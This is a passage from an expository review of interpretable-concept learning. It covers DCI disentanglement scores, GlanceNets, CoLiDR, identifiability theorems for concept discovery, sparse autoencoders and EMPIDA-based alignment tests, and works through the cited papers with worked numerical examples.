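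When size and angle were strongly correlated, one variable typically encoded the trend of both rising together, and another encoded deviations from that trend. The usual disentanglement scores average over all factors, so they can still be high despite this problem if the other factors are well disentangled.

The same repairs still helped. Using 100 labelled images to convert the two mixed variables into size and angle reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. Using 10,000 labels did little better, at 0.15 and 0.10. Training on pairs that differ in one factor often produced perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs had the same correlation as the rest of the data. This result is encouraging, but the method requires pairs in which only one factor changes. A video of a robot arm can provide them, but it would be hard to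 find such pairs for a person's height and foot length.

### The DCI score

The most common way to score a representation when the true factors are known comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a predictor for each factor using all the learned variables, and records the importance R_ij of variable i for predicting factor j. In a linear predictor, this is the absolute value of a weight. For each variable, one then converts the importances into shares and computes

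P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik, D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where K is the number of factors and k runs over them. D_i is 1 if the variable matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each variable's share of the total importance, so an unused variable doesn't count.

For example, two variables might have importances (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for two factors. The first has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D₁ = 0.53. The second has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so D₂ = 0.28. Each variable's importances add up to 1, so the two variables have equal weight and D is the average of their scores, 0.40. This seems low for a representation in which each variable is mostly about one factor because even a little mixing raises entropy steeply.

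Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor to measure whether one variable is enough to capture it. Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors. The three scores can differ widely. For example, if M1 = G1 + G2 and M2 = G2 − G1, a linear predictor recovers both factors perfectly, but the disentanglement score D is 0. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) uses such a case to argue that researchers should also report how complex a predictor must be to extract the factors.

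Disentanglement scores depend heavily on the choice of predictor. On images of teapots, Eastwood and Williams gave a β-VAE a score of 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and 0.86, so the larger β made little difference.

*GlanceNets*, in which Marconato and colleagues used DCI to measure alignment, gives a different formula. It divides each importance by the sum over the learned variables instead of the factors, and leaves out the "1 −". Suppose two variables are equally good copies of size and a third represents position. No variable mixes factors, so D = 1, but the printed formula treats the copies as a fault. The difference is probably a slip in the write-up, because the paper says that copies do no harm, and the software library used for the experiments divides by the sum over factors.

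### How many labels, and which concepts get lost

Kazhdan and colleagues had to label almost 40% of the training points to get concept accuracy above 60%, whether they used bottleneck models or an autoencoder trained on pairs. This is puzzling if 100 labels are enough to disentangle dSprites. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because 500 labels made up about 1% of the data in a related experiment, which suggests that 40% meant something like 20,000 images.

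The studies' choice of measures may be part of the explanation. A disentanglement score is high if each variable represents one factor, even noisily. Accuracy on dSprites requires the factor's exact value, and a variable can rise steadily as a shape moves from left to right without distinguishing the 17th horizontal position from the 18th. Someone who only wants to know whether a shape is left of centre may therefore need far fewer labels than the 40% suggests.

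Kazhdan and colleagues also compared which concepts the methods lose. When they extracted concepts from a network already trained for a task, 500 labels were enough to reproduce the network's answers well. But as in their earlier extraction study, they had trouble extracting concepts that the task did not need, which training had not rewarded the network for keeping.

A variational autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole image, which encourages it to keep concepts that no task requires. It favours "loud" concepts, those that change many pixels. If a white square of 20 by 20 pixels moves 20 pixels to the right, 800 pixels change, but if it moves by one pixel, only 40 do. Position is therefore much louder in a dataset where shapes move across the whole image than in one where they barely move. When Kazhdan and colleagues made the two position concepts louder, the autoencoder became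 considerably worse at learning the other three, while the bottleneck model, trained directly on labels, was much less affected. How loud colour is depends on which colours are in the data. They see a fairness problem here. An autoencoder could, for instance, capture the colour of a patient's skin but miss a small, medically important mark on it.

### GlanceNets

Marconato and colleagues combine the two approaches in GlanceNets, which are concept bottleneck models built around a variational autoencoder. A linear classifier predicts the class y from the named concept variables M_C alone. The remaining variables are unnamed and are used only to reconstruct the image. Without them, the concept variables would also have to encode details such as the background, because the decoder would have no other source for those details.

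The prior differs too. An ordinary variational autoencoder compares every image with the same bell curve, while a GlanceNet has a separate one for each class, p(M | y). Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

−log p(x | M) − log p(y | M_C) + β KL(q(M | x) ‖ p(M | y)) + γ Ω,

averaged over the encoder's random draws. The first two terms are the errors in redrawing the image and predicting the class, and β and γ are weights. The last term applies only to images with concept labels. It rescales each label g to lie between 0 and 1 and compares it with s(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the value of the matching variable:

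Ω = −Σ [g log s(m) + (1 − g) log(1 − s(m))].

For a shape a quarter of the way across the image, g = 0.25, and the term is smallest when m = −1.1. For a shape halfway across, it is smallest when m = 0. The labels therefore determine which variable represents position and keep the positions in order, which disentanglement alone would not do.

The class acts as an auxiliary variable, but it cannot identify the factors if the classes differ only in the centres of their bell curves, because the rotation problem remains. Marconato and colleagues therefore rely on the concept labels for alignment. A GlanceNet can also reject inputs unlike its training data, to guard against concept leakage.

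The GlanceNets paper compared its models with ordinary bottleneck models that had the same encoder and classifier, using dSprites, MPI3D (images of objects held by a robot arm) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). For each dataset, it tested five levels of labelling, from 1% to 100% of the training images, and measured alignment with a linear DCI score. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 settings. The gap was as large as 15 percentage points on dSprites and never below 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points with all the labels, but GlanceNets had no advantage when only 1% or 10% of the portraits had labels. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate at predicting the class in 14 of the 15 settings.

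These are solid gains, but labels seem to matter more than the architecture. On dSprites and MPI3D, both kinds of model reached very high alignment with only 1% of the labels, and on CelebA both improved as the number of labels grew. The comparison also doesn't show which addition helps, because a GlanceNet adds a decoder, unnamed variables and a different prior together. The largest gaps came from datasets that contain nearly every combination of factors. Given what Träuble and colleagues found about correlated factors, the CelebA result is a better guide to real photographs, even though it covers only ten attributes that ordinary bottleneck models can learn well.

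### Building concepts out of factors

GlanceNets treat each named concept as a generative factor. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *CoLiDR* that human concepts are often not generative factors. In CelebA, "black hair" and "blond hair" are separate attributes, though both depend on hair colour, and "attractive" depends on many factors. Forcing one variable to follow each attribute can entangle the underlying factors.

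CoLiDR therefore learns factors and concepts in separate steps. A β-VAE first turns the image into a representation with 64 variables for artificial images or 512 for photographs. Each variable M_j then passes through its own small network a_j, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results:

c_i = b_i + Σ_j w_ij a_j(M_j).

Suppose M1 represents shape and M2 horizontal position. For the concept "heart left of centre", a₁ can be 1 for hearts and 0 for other shapes, and a₂ can be 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The sum is 2 only if both conditions hold, so a threshold of 1.5 gives the concept. The weights show what the concept consists of. However, if each variable holds exactly one factor, no threshold on such a sum can express "either a heart on the left or another shape on the right".

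Further networks reconstruct the factors from the concepts, and training penalises the difference between the original and reconstructed values. "Heart left of centre" does not determine a shape's exact position, so CoLiDR adds concepts without labels or names to hold the remaining information. The classifier uses only the named concepts. Another penalty pushes the outputs of the small networks towards zero, so that each concept depends on few factors.

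Sinha and colleagues compared their model with a concept bottleneck model and a GlanceNet without the step that rejects unusual inputs. These are the shares of correct answers on the final task:

| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebA | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| GlanceNet | 93.1% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 51.7% |
| CoLiDR | 92.9% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

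The paper says that versions of CoLiDR outperform the bottleneck model on three of the four datasets, but on CelebA the best version only ties with it, and the other differences are small. Concept errors were also nearly the same, except on the animal photographs, where they were 33% for the bottleneck model, 36% for CoLiDR and 44% for GlanceNet. CoLiDR was much better than the bottleneck model at finding the right part of the image, with an overlap between heatmaps and reference regions of 0.63 compared with 0.24.

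None of this shows that the variables underneath the concepts are generative factors. Sinha and colleagues say it is safe to assume the variables are independent because of how a variational autoencoder works. But rotating the axes can mix the factors and still leave the variables independent. CoLiDR has labels for concepts but not for factors, and a weighted sum of mixed variables can often still produce the right concept. An explanation that lists the "factors" behind "wavy hair" may therefore list mixtures of factors.

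Sinha and colleagues' later model, which builds concepts for a specific task, arranges factors and concepts as a causal graph in which arrows run only from factors to concepts. A matrix A holds the strength of each arrow, clipped to between −1 and 1. This time they supply labels for the factors, because unlabelled data cannot identify them, and the task determines the concepts. Somebody must therefore know and label the factors, and the experiments use only dSprites and Shapes3D, where a program supplies those labels. Somebody must also read the matrix to work out what each concept means.

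Training an autoencoder from scratch is no longer the obvious way to reduce the number of labels needed for real photographs. The GlanceNet and CoLiDR experiments shrank every photograph to 64 by 64 pixels. An alternative is to start from the vectors that a large pretrained model computes and extend a few human labels to similar images. However, this approach does not include anything to separate the concepts, so it may predict them well enough to be useful but leave them entangled.

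## Finding concepts without labels

Sometimes nobody has labelled any concepts, or even knows which ones to label. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the network had learned to rely on darkness. Someone investigating the mistake would want the explanation to include "darkness", but would probably not have thought to label it beforehand.

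Concept discovery methods search a trained network's representation for concepts, usually as directions. Leemann and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, such a method should provably find the factors that generated the data when those factors are known. If it can't, there is little reason to trust it when the factors are unknown.

### Undoing an unknown mixture

Leemann and colleagues write z for the factors and e for the representation, and keep the letter M for a matrix. They assume that there are K factors, that the representation has K values, and that

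e = Dz

for some invertible matrix D. The network has thus kept every factor but mixed them together linearly. The task is to find a matrix M that undoes the mixture, so that

Me = PSz.

S multiplies each factor by a nonzero number and P reorders the factors, so each entry of Me depends on exactly one factor.

For example, if e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + z₂, then e₁ − e₂ = z₁ and 2e₂ − e₁ = z₂, so the rows of M should be (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Finding M is easy if we know D. Without D, every invertible M gives a set of K variables, and we need other information to tell which set is right.

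The assumption e = Dz avoids the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues by treating the nonlinear part of the generative process as already undone by training. This is a strong assumption, since a classifier may have discarded factors irrelevant to its task or encoded them nonlinearly.

Leemann and colleagues then give four sets of conditions, each of which is enough to find M:

| Method | Distribution of the factors | Further conditions |
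|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network stores the factors in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any | Each factor changes different pixels; the encoder is "faithful" |
| Independent mechanisms | Any | The factors' effects on the pixels are orthogonal, and their sizes vary unequally; the encoder is "faithful" |

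### Clues in the distribution of the factors

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Suppose two uncorrelated factors have variances of 9 and 1, and the network rotates their axes by 45 degrees. The covariance of the two values in e is then (9 − 1)/2 = 4, and only the original axes bring it to zero. If both variances were 1, the covariance would be zero at every angle, so the method could not identify the original axes. It also fails if the network stores the factors in directions that aren't perpendicular, and Leemann and colleagues consider perpendicular storage rather unlikely in practice.

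Independent component analysis works for any invertible mixture, but requires the original variables to be independent. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network computes e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ − z₂. Principal component analysis can't recover z₁ and z₂ because e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variances. But e₁ and e₂ aren't independent, because if e₁ is 2, then z₁ and z₂ are both +1 and e₂ must be 0. Independent component analysis searches for an M that removes all such dependence.

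If both factors followed a bell curve, the rotation problem would return. One such factor does no harm, because it could only be mixed unnoticed with another bell-curve factor. The independence requirement is harder to satisfy. For example, head colour and wing colour are correlated in birds, as are darkness and the presence of jack-o'-lanterns.

### Clues in the pixels

The other two methods allow any correlation between the factors and rely instead on how each factor changes an image. Under the disjoint condition, small changes in different factors affect different pixels. For example, one factor might control a bird's wings and another its legs. The pixels each factor affects can vary from image to image, so the bird can be anywhere in the photograph.

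Orthogonality is a weaker condition. It requires that when two factors are each changed slightly, the pixel changes from one, multiplied pixel by pixel by those from the other, sum to zero. For a bar three pixels wide, a change in brightness might alter the pixels by (1, 1, 1), and a small shift to the right by (−1, 0, 1). The products sum to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the two factors are orthogonal even though they affect some of the same pixels.

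Nobody can measure these effects directly, because the process that generated the photographs is unknown. But one can compute the encoder's gradients, which give how strongly each value in e responds to each pixel. These gradients reveal the factors' effects only if the encoder is faithful, meaning that e = Dz and that the encoder responds only to image changes that some factor could cause.

Suppose one corner is black in every image. An encoder could be highly sensitive to that corner, and its outputs on the data wouldn't show this because the corner never changes. But the sensitivity would appear in the encoder's gradients and interfere with the search for concepts. Leemann and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the gradients of real networks tend to highlight relevant parts of the image, though noisily.

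The algorithm looks for an M that makes the gradients of the variables in Me disjoint or orthogonal. For each image, it scales every gradient to length 1 and penalises overlap between any two. The disjoint version drops the minus signs before measuring overlap, so the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) count as overlapping completely, although they don't overlap at all in the orthogonal version.

That difference is why the orthogonal version needs the extra condition about sizes. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an image in which one factor controls the left half of the sky and another the right half. The sky could equally be divided into upper and lower halves, whose effects are also orthogonal. The example is slightly loose, because no linear mixture turns left and right into upper and lower. But a mixture can turn them into total brightness and the difference in brightness between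 the two halves. If the gradients for left and right are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gradients for the sum and the difference are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also orthogonal.

A second image can distinguish the true factors from their sum and difference. Suppose the gradient for the left half doubles to (2, 0), while the gradient for the right half stays at (0, 1). The sum and the difference then have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, so only the true factors are orthogonal in both images. If both gradients had doubled, the dot product would have been 4 − 4 = 0 and the ambiguity would have remained. The sizes of the effects must therefore change by different proportions between at least two images.

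### How well the four methods work

Leemann and colleagues first checked the theory on two artificial datasets, using encoders they computed exactly instead of training. They measured success with the DCI score, which is 1 when each variable matches one factor. In FourBars, three bars change brightness and a fourth moves up and down, all in separate pixels. The disjoint method's conditions hold here, and it scored 1.00. The orthogonal method needs the sizes of the effects to vary unequally, which they don't in FourBars, and it scored 0.24. In ColorBar, a single bar changes colour, width and height, so the factors share pixels. This breaks the disjoint method's conditions but meets those of the orthogonal method, and they scored 0.26 and 1.00 respectively.

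The next test was more realistic. The researchers trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on Shapes3D, the dataset of computer-drawn scenes, after correlating two of its six factors. They then applied each method to the trained representations. These are the scores when floor colour and background colour were correlated:

| Autoencoder | No further method | Principal components | Independent components | Orthogonal effects | Disjoint pixels |
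|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With two other correlated pairs included, the disjoint method gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases, with improvements of up to 29%. This is a little surprising, because an object's size and colour affect some of the same pixels. The researchers suspect that the disjoint version is easier to optimise. In the twelfth case, it lowered FactorVAE's score from 0.71 to 0.56, and someone without labels could not have known that it would make this representation worse.

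When all factors were normally distributed, both new methods improved on the β-VAE by about 0.15 as long as the correlation between two factors was 0.85 or lower. Above that, they did no better than the β-VAE alone, possibly because it had merged the two factors into one.

The results were weaker for an ordinary classifier. The researchers trained one to sort the scenes into eight classes, which depended on four of the factors. They again correlated floor and background colour, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller typical gap between the two means a stronger correlation:

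| Typical gap | No further method | Principal components | Independent components | Orthogonal effects | Disjoint pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

When the factors were uncorrelated, independent component analysis scored much higher than the other methods, partly because a classifier's representation forms clusters, which are very unlike a bell curve. When the factors were correlated, the disjoint method always scored highest, but its lead was small, in some cases about the size of the uncertainty in the scores, and a score near 0.4 means the factors are still badly mixed. The paper's advice is to use independent component analysis if there is evidence that the factors are independent, and the disjoint method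 for images otherwise.

### Recovering only the concepts one cares about

A photograph may depend on thousands of factors, most of which are irrelevant to any particular explanation. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only a few chosen concepts, a weaker goal than recovering every factor. They define a simple concept, such as the redness of an object, as a direction a in the space of hidden variables z. The concept's value for an image is the product a · z.

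Their method doesn't need a label for every image, but it does need collections of images that somebody or something has filtered. One dataset is unfiltered, and the others favour particular values of one or more concepts, such as dark red objects. If the filter selects images with a concept value near b, and its errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², the hidden variables in the filtered data have the density

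p_filtered(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(b − a · z)² / 2σ²).

Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms gives

log [p_filtered(z) / p(z)] = −(b − a · z)² / 2σ² + constant.

The density p(z) cancels, along with its complicated correlations, so the ratio depends only on the concept. A classifier that learns to distinguish filtered from unfiltered images has to estimate this ratio, so it also learns about a · z.

A single filtered dataset isn't enough. If the filter selects objects of size 5, the ratio is the same for sizes 4 and 6, because both are one step away. A second dataset centred on size 8 distinguishes them. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n concepts typically require n + 1 filtered datasets plus the unfiltered one. For any two concepts, some dataset must also be filtered on the first but not the second. Recovering five concepts among 1,000 hidden variables would take about seven datasets, whereas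 recovering all 1,000 variables would usually take about 1,000. The theorem doesn't require knowing which concepts each filter used. It guarantees recovery of each concept's values up to a shift and a change of scale, and doesn't cover the other variables.

The experiments are much smaller than that example. With up to four concepts among eight hidden variables, the average correlation between learned and true concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98. The researchers also made a language model with 7 billion parameters more truthful by treating concepts as directions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an earlier method. However, the researchers assumed that truth was already a direction in the model, so this experiment doesn't test the theorem.

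### Learning from differences between classes

Most datasets come with class labels, such as the species of an animal, even if they lack concept labels. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show when class labels are enough to identify the hidden concepts. They separate concepts whose distribution depends on the class from background concepts, such as lighting, whose distribution doesn't.

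The first theorem concerns pairs of classes. Suppose sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other.

To separate every class-dependent concept from every other, the classes must be sufficiently diverse. For each concept there must be one class that has it, and one or more classes that lack it but between them have all the other concepts. Three animals with two concepts each are enough for three concepts:

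| Concept | Wasp | Clownfish | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winged | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aquatic | No | Yes | Yes |

The wasp is striped, while the duck is winged and aquatic but not striped. The same argument works for "winged" and "aquatic". Under this condition, Zheng and colleagues prove that one can recover each concept up to its order and an invertible change of scale, and separate the background concepts from them as a group. Even without the condition, one can recover the table of which classes have which concepts. Earlier theorems typically needed 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, which would be seven here. The condition fails if, say, all dog breeds in the data share the concepts "barks" and "furry" and nothing tells them apart.

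The word "nonparametric" in the title means that the theorem doesn't assume a formula for how concepts produce images. It still makes substantial assumptions. The process must be smooth and reversible, the data must be varied enough, the learned model must not link classes to more concepts than necessary, and the concepts must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related in general but independent among birds. Independence within a class is less plausible for measurements such as height and foot length, which are correlated even among adult men.

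In tests on artificial data, their models recovered the concepts better when the conditions held. With photographs of clothing, varying one learned variable changed a pullover's sleeve length, and varying others changed its torso length or shoulder width. Some variables learned from photographs of faces remained entangled, as the theory allows when classes share too many concepts.

### Which changes would go unnoticed?

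Each of these theorems has its own long proof, but *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a common method for proving such results. Suppose we replace the concepts c with a reversible function of them, τ(c), and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. If the new model still satisfies all the assumptions, we cannot tell from the data which version is true.

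Let T_Q be the set of changes that are compatible with the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed, and T_K the set compatible with the assumptions about how they produce the representation. The main theorem states that if

T_Q ∩ T_K ⊆ G,

where G is a set of harmless changes, then the concepts are identifiable up to those changes. The theorem allows noise between the concepts and the representation, provided that the noise never makes two different distributions look identical. It also requires all permitted concept distributions to cover the same range of values.

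Independent component analysis is an example. If the mixture is linear, τ must be linear too. If the concepts are also independent and each has a variance of 1, τ can only be a rotation or reflection. Squires and Ravikumar say that if at most one concept follows a bell curve, τ can only change the order of the concepts. They overlook changes of sign, which also preserve independence and variance. This omission hardly affects the mathematics, but a reversed sign matters when interpreting the result, because a variable for size would then increase as objects shrink.

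Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the theorem to data with an auxiliary variable, which they call an attribute. An attribute, such as a drug given to cells, influences the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts produce the data. Their central quantity compares an attribute a with a reference attribute a₀:

Δ(c) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

If two models fit the data equally well under all observed attributes, a change τ that preserves Δ for every attribute must connect their concepts. Rajendran and colleagues use the same kind of cancellation, in which whatever the two conditions have in common drops out.

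Suppose two concepts are independent standard normals under the reference condition, and a drug raises the mean of the first by 1. Then Δ(c) = c₁ − ½. This comparison contains information about c₁ but none about c₂, so a second drug that affects c₂ would help. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of models, the data determine all the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture and a constant offset if the conditions shift the concepts in enough different directions. If the conditions cover only some directions, the guarantee applies only to those.

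Recovering concepts only up to a linear mixture is a weak guarantee for explanations, because c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ would be just as acceptable as c₁ and c₂. It can still be enough for prediction. If treatments affect the logarithm of the concept density only individually and in pairs, then data from the untreated condition, each treatment alone and each pair determine the data for all combinations. With ten treatments, 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 conditions would determine all 1,024. The theory doesn't cover interventions that fix a concept at an exact value, because the densities in Δ would then have no common range.

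### Sparse autoencoders

Leemann and colleagues assume that a representation has at most as many concepts as values. But many researchers think a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In this view, each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap, which works as long as few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it, an encoder turns the layer's values e into a much longer list of features, a decoder rebuilds e from the list, and training minimises

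‖e − dec(enc(e))‖² + λ‖enc(e)‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding e. The second adds up the sizes of the features, and minimizing it tends to make most of them zero.

According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), principal component analysis found some important directions in neural networks, but few had a single clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders did much better, judged by both people and automated scores from language models. This success is an empirical finding, since sparse features aren't guaranteed to make sense to people. It doesn't show that a feature is a variable the network uses, or that another training run would find it again. Squires and Ravikumar cite experiments in which the same autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, found very different features.

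Their theorem helps to explain when this can happen. Suppose e = Gc, where each column of the matrix G is a concept's direction and at most s concepts are active at a time. The spark of G is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If

spark(G) > 2s,

and the data cover all combinations of up to s concepts, then both the directions and the concept values are identifiable up to order and scale. The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same e. If one uses s concepts and the other uses s different ones, subtracting them gives a linear dependence among at most 2s columns.

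In a layer with two values and three concepts whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any two directions are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. If only one concept is ever active, the condition holds because 3 > 2, and the data form three separate lines. If two can be active together, the values (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

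Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce this condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, using the decoder's matrix as G. Computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large matrices, but a standard lower bound is easier to compute. It is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If μ is 0.1, the spark is at least 11, which is enough for five active features. For 30 active features, μ would have to be below 0.017, so every pair of directions would have to be almost perpendicular. Failing this check doesn't prove that the features are wrong, because the spark can be higher than the bound. Passing it rules out only other models that also satisfy the condition.

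Two other theoretical studies reach compatible conclusions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that standard sparse autoencoders don't recover the true features in general, and may make them too weak or lose them. If the true features are extremely sparse, however, the best solution is unique and correct. The paper also proposes giving less weight to the parts of the representation that mix the most features. For one statistical model of the data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the layer's values, and gives a training algorithm that recovers them.

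The penalty in the usual training objective can weaken features. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength of 5, and λ is 2. The autoencoder minimises (5 − a)² + 2a, where a is the strength it assigns to the feature, which gives a = 4. A feature with a true strength of 0.8 gets a strength of 0, because any positive a would make the objective larger.

These results are a reason to be cautious with sparse autoencoders, but even an unstable set of features can suggest hypotheses that researchers can test by changing the network's internal values. Claiming that the features are the network's own concepts requires more evidence, including agreement between training runs. The theorems also assume that the model fits the data exactly, and Squires and Ravikumar describe the case of an inexact fit as an open problem.

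### Variables without names

Even with a perfect identifiability theorem, the recovered variables have no names, because Me = PSz leaves open which variable is which and which end of each scale means "large". Yi and colleagues distinguish their hidden "concepts" from the human-facing features that interpretability researchers usually look for.

In practice, researchers name the variables by looking at images or by comparing the variables with labels. Leemann and colleagues applied the disjoint method to a network trained on the CUB bird photographs and extracted 30 variables. The images with the highest values of the first variable showed white birds, and those with the lowest showed mostly black ones. To confirm this impression, the researchers compared the variable with CUB's annotations for "primary colour: white", so they still needed concept labels. Zheng and colleagues named a variable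 "sleeve length" after changing its value and looking at the resulting pullovers.

The examples that activate a feature can fit several names for it. One feature in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* becomes active just before a language model writes the word "class" in computer code. It might represent the word itself, the start of a definition, or a decision to organise the program in a certain way. Testing the feature on a program that defines a class without using that word would help distinguish these possibilities.

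## Testing whether learned variables match a person's concepts

Changing one property at a time and seeing which variables change is a safer way to name variables than looking at the images that activate them. Marconato and colleagues base their definition of alignment on this kind of test, which they call name transfer.

### Turning one knob at a time

In a thought experiment, a person has a knob for each concept they can name and a display of the network's learned variables. Turning the "size" knob makes the object in the image larger and changes nothing else. If one variable changes with this knob and stays the same when they turn any other knob, the person can call it "size". Turning a knob is an intervention, so correlations between size and other properties in the original data can't mislead the person.

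Marconato and colleagues start with the simple case in which the person understands some of the generative factors directly, so each knob controls one factor Gᵢ. The same definition then applies to the person's own concepts, H. The learned variables are aligned if each can be written as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where G_π(j) is the one factor that Mⱼ depends on, Nⱼ is independent noise and μⱼ is a function that meets the second of these conditions:

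1. As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, forcing the other factors to new values leaves Mⱼ unchanged. Every factor that the person wants to name must also have at least one variable.
2. As G_π(j) increases, the average of Mⱼ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

Two variables can represent the same factor, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, because the person can tell that both depend on that factor. The first condition also prevents unnamed factors from affecting the named variables, and Marconato and colleagues prove that this rules out concept leakage.

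The second condition is easiest to see with two ways of storing a horizontal position g between 0 and 1:

| g | (g − 0.5)² | g³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.343 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.729 |

Both variables depend only on position, so both are disentangled. But (g − 0.5)² falls and then rises as the shape moves right, and it is 0.04 at both g = 0.3 and g = 0.7, so it doesn't show which side the shape is on. It would be aligned with "distance from the centre", but it isn't aligned with "horizontal position". The other variable, g³, is aligned with "horizontal position" because it always rises as the shape moves right, although it hardly changes near the left edge.

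### PIDA and EMPIDA

To measure how well a variable meets the first condition, Marconato and colleagues adapt a quantity from Suter and colleagues called PIDA, short for post-interventional disagreement:

PIDA = d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ)) ).

G₋ᵢ stands for all factors except Gᵢ, and d measures how different two distributions are. One fixes Gᵢ and records how Mⱼ varies while the other factors vary as usual. Then one also forces the other factors to particular values and records how much the distribution of Mⱼ changes. EMPIDA takes the worst case over the other factors and averages it over the values of Gᵢ:

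EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = E over gᵢ of [ max over g₋ᵢ of PIDA ].

Because of the maximum, a single rare combination that disturbs Mⱼ counts in full.

Suppose size and position are independent, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M₁ = size + 0.2 × position. With size fixed at 1, M₁ averages 1.1. Forcing position to 1 changes this average to 1.2, and forcing it to 0 changes it to 1.0. If d is the difference between the averages before and after forcing position, PIDA is 0.1 in both cases. The same happens with size fixed at 0, so EMPIDA for size is 0.1. For position it is 0.5, because M₁ still changes with size when position is fixed. M₁ therefore mostly represents size, but also depends slightly on position.

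Suter and colleagues always used the difference between averages. Marconato and colleagues allow other measures, since a factor could change the spread of a variable's values without changing their average.

A representation is disentangled if every variable has at least one factor for which EMPIDA is zero:

maxⱼ minᵢ EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = 0.

Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the first condition for alignment if the noise terms are independent. If Mⱼ depends on only one factor, the others can't affect it once that factor is fixed. If it depends on two, changing one can still affect it when the other is fixed. Disentanglement is therefore necessary for alignment but not sufficient, as the example (g − 0.5)² shows.

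The equivalence is not quite exact, because an EMPIDA of zero rules out mixing but doesn't show that every concept has a variable. If two variables both copy size and none represents position, every variable still scores zero for some factor. So does a variable that never changes.

### Blocks of variables

Some concepts, such as shape, have values with no natural order. Networks often represent these with a one-hot code, which has one variable per value: (1, 0, 0) for a square, (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse and (0, 0, 1) for a heart. In other cases, several variables jointly represent several related concepts. For example, the rotated coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2 each mix horizontal and vertical position, but together they represent position.

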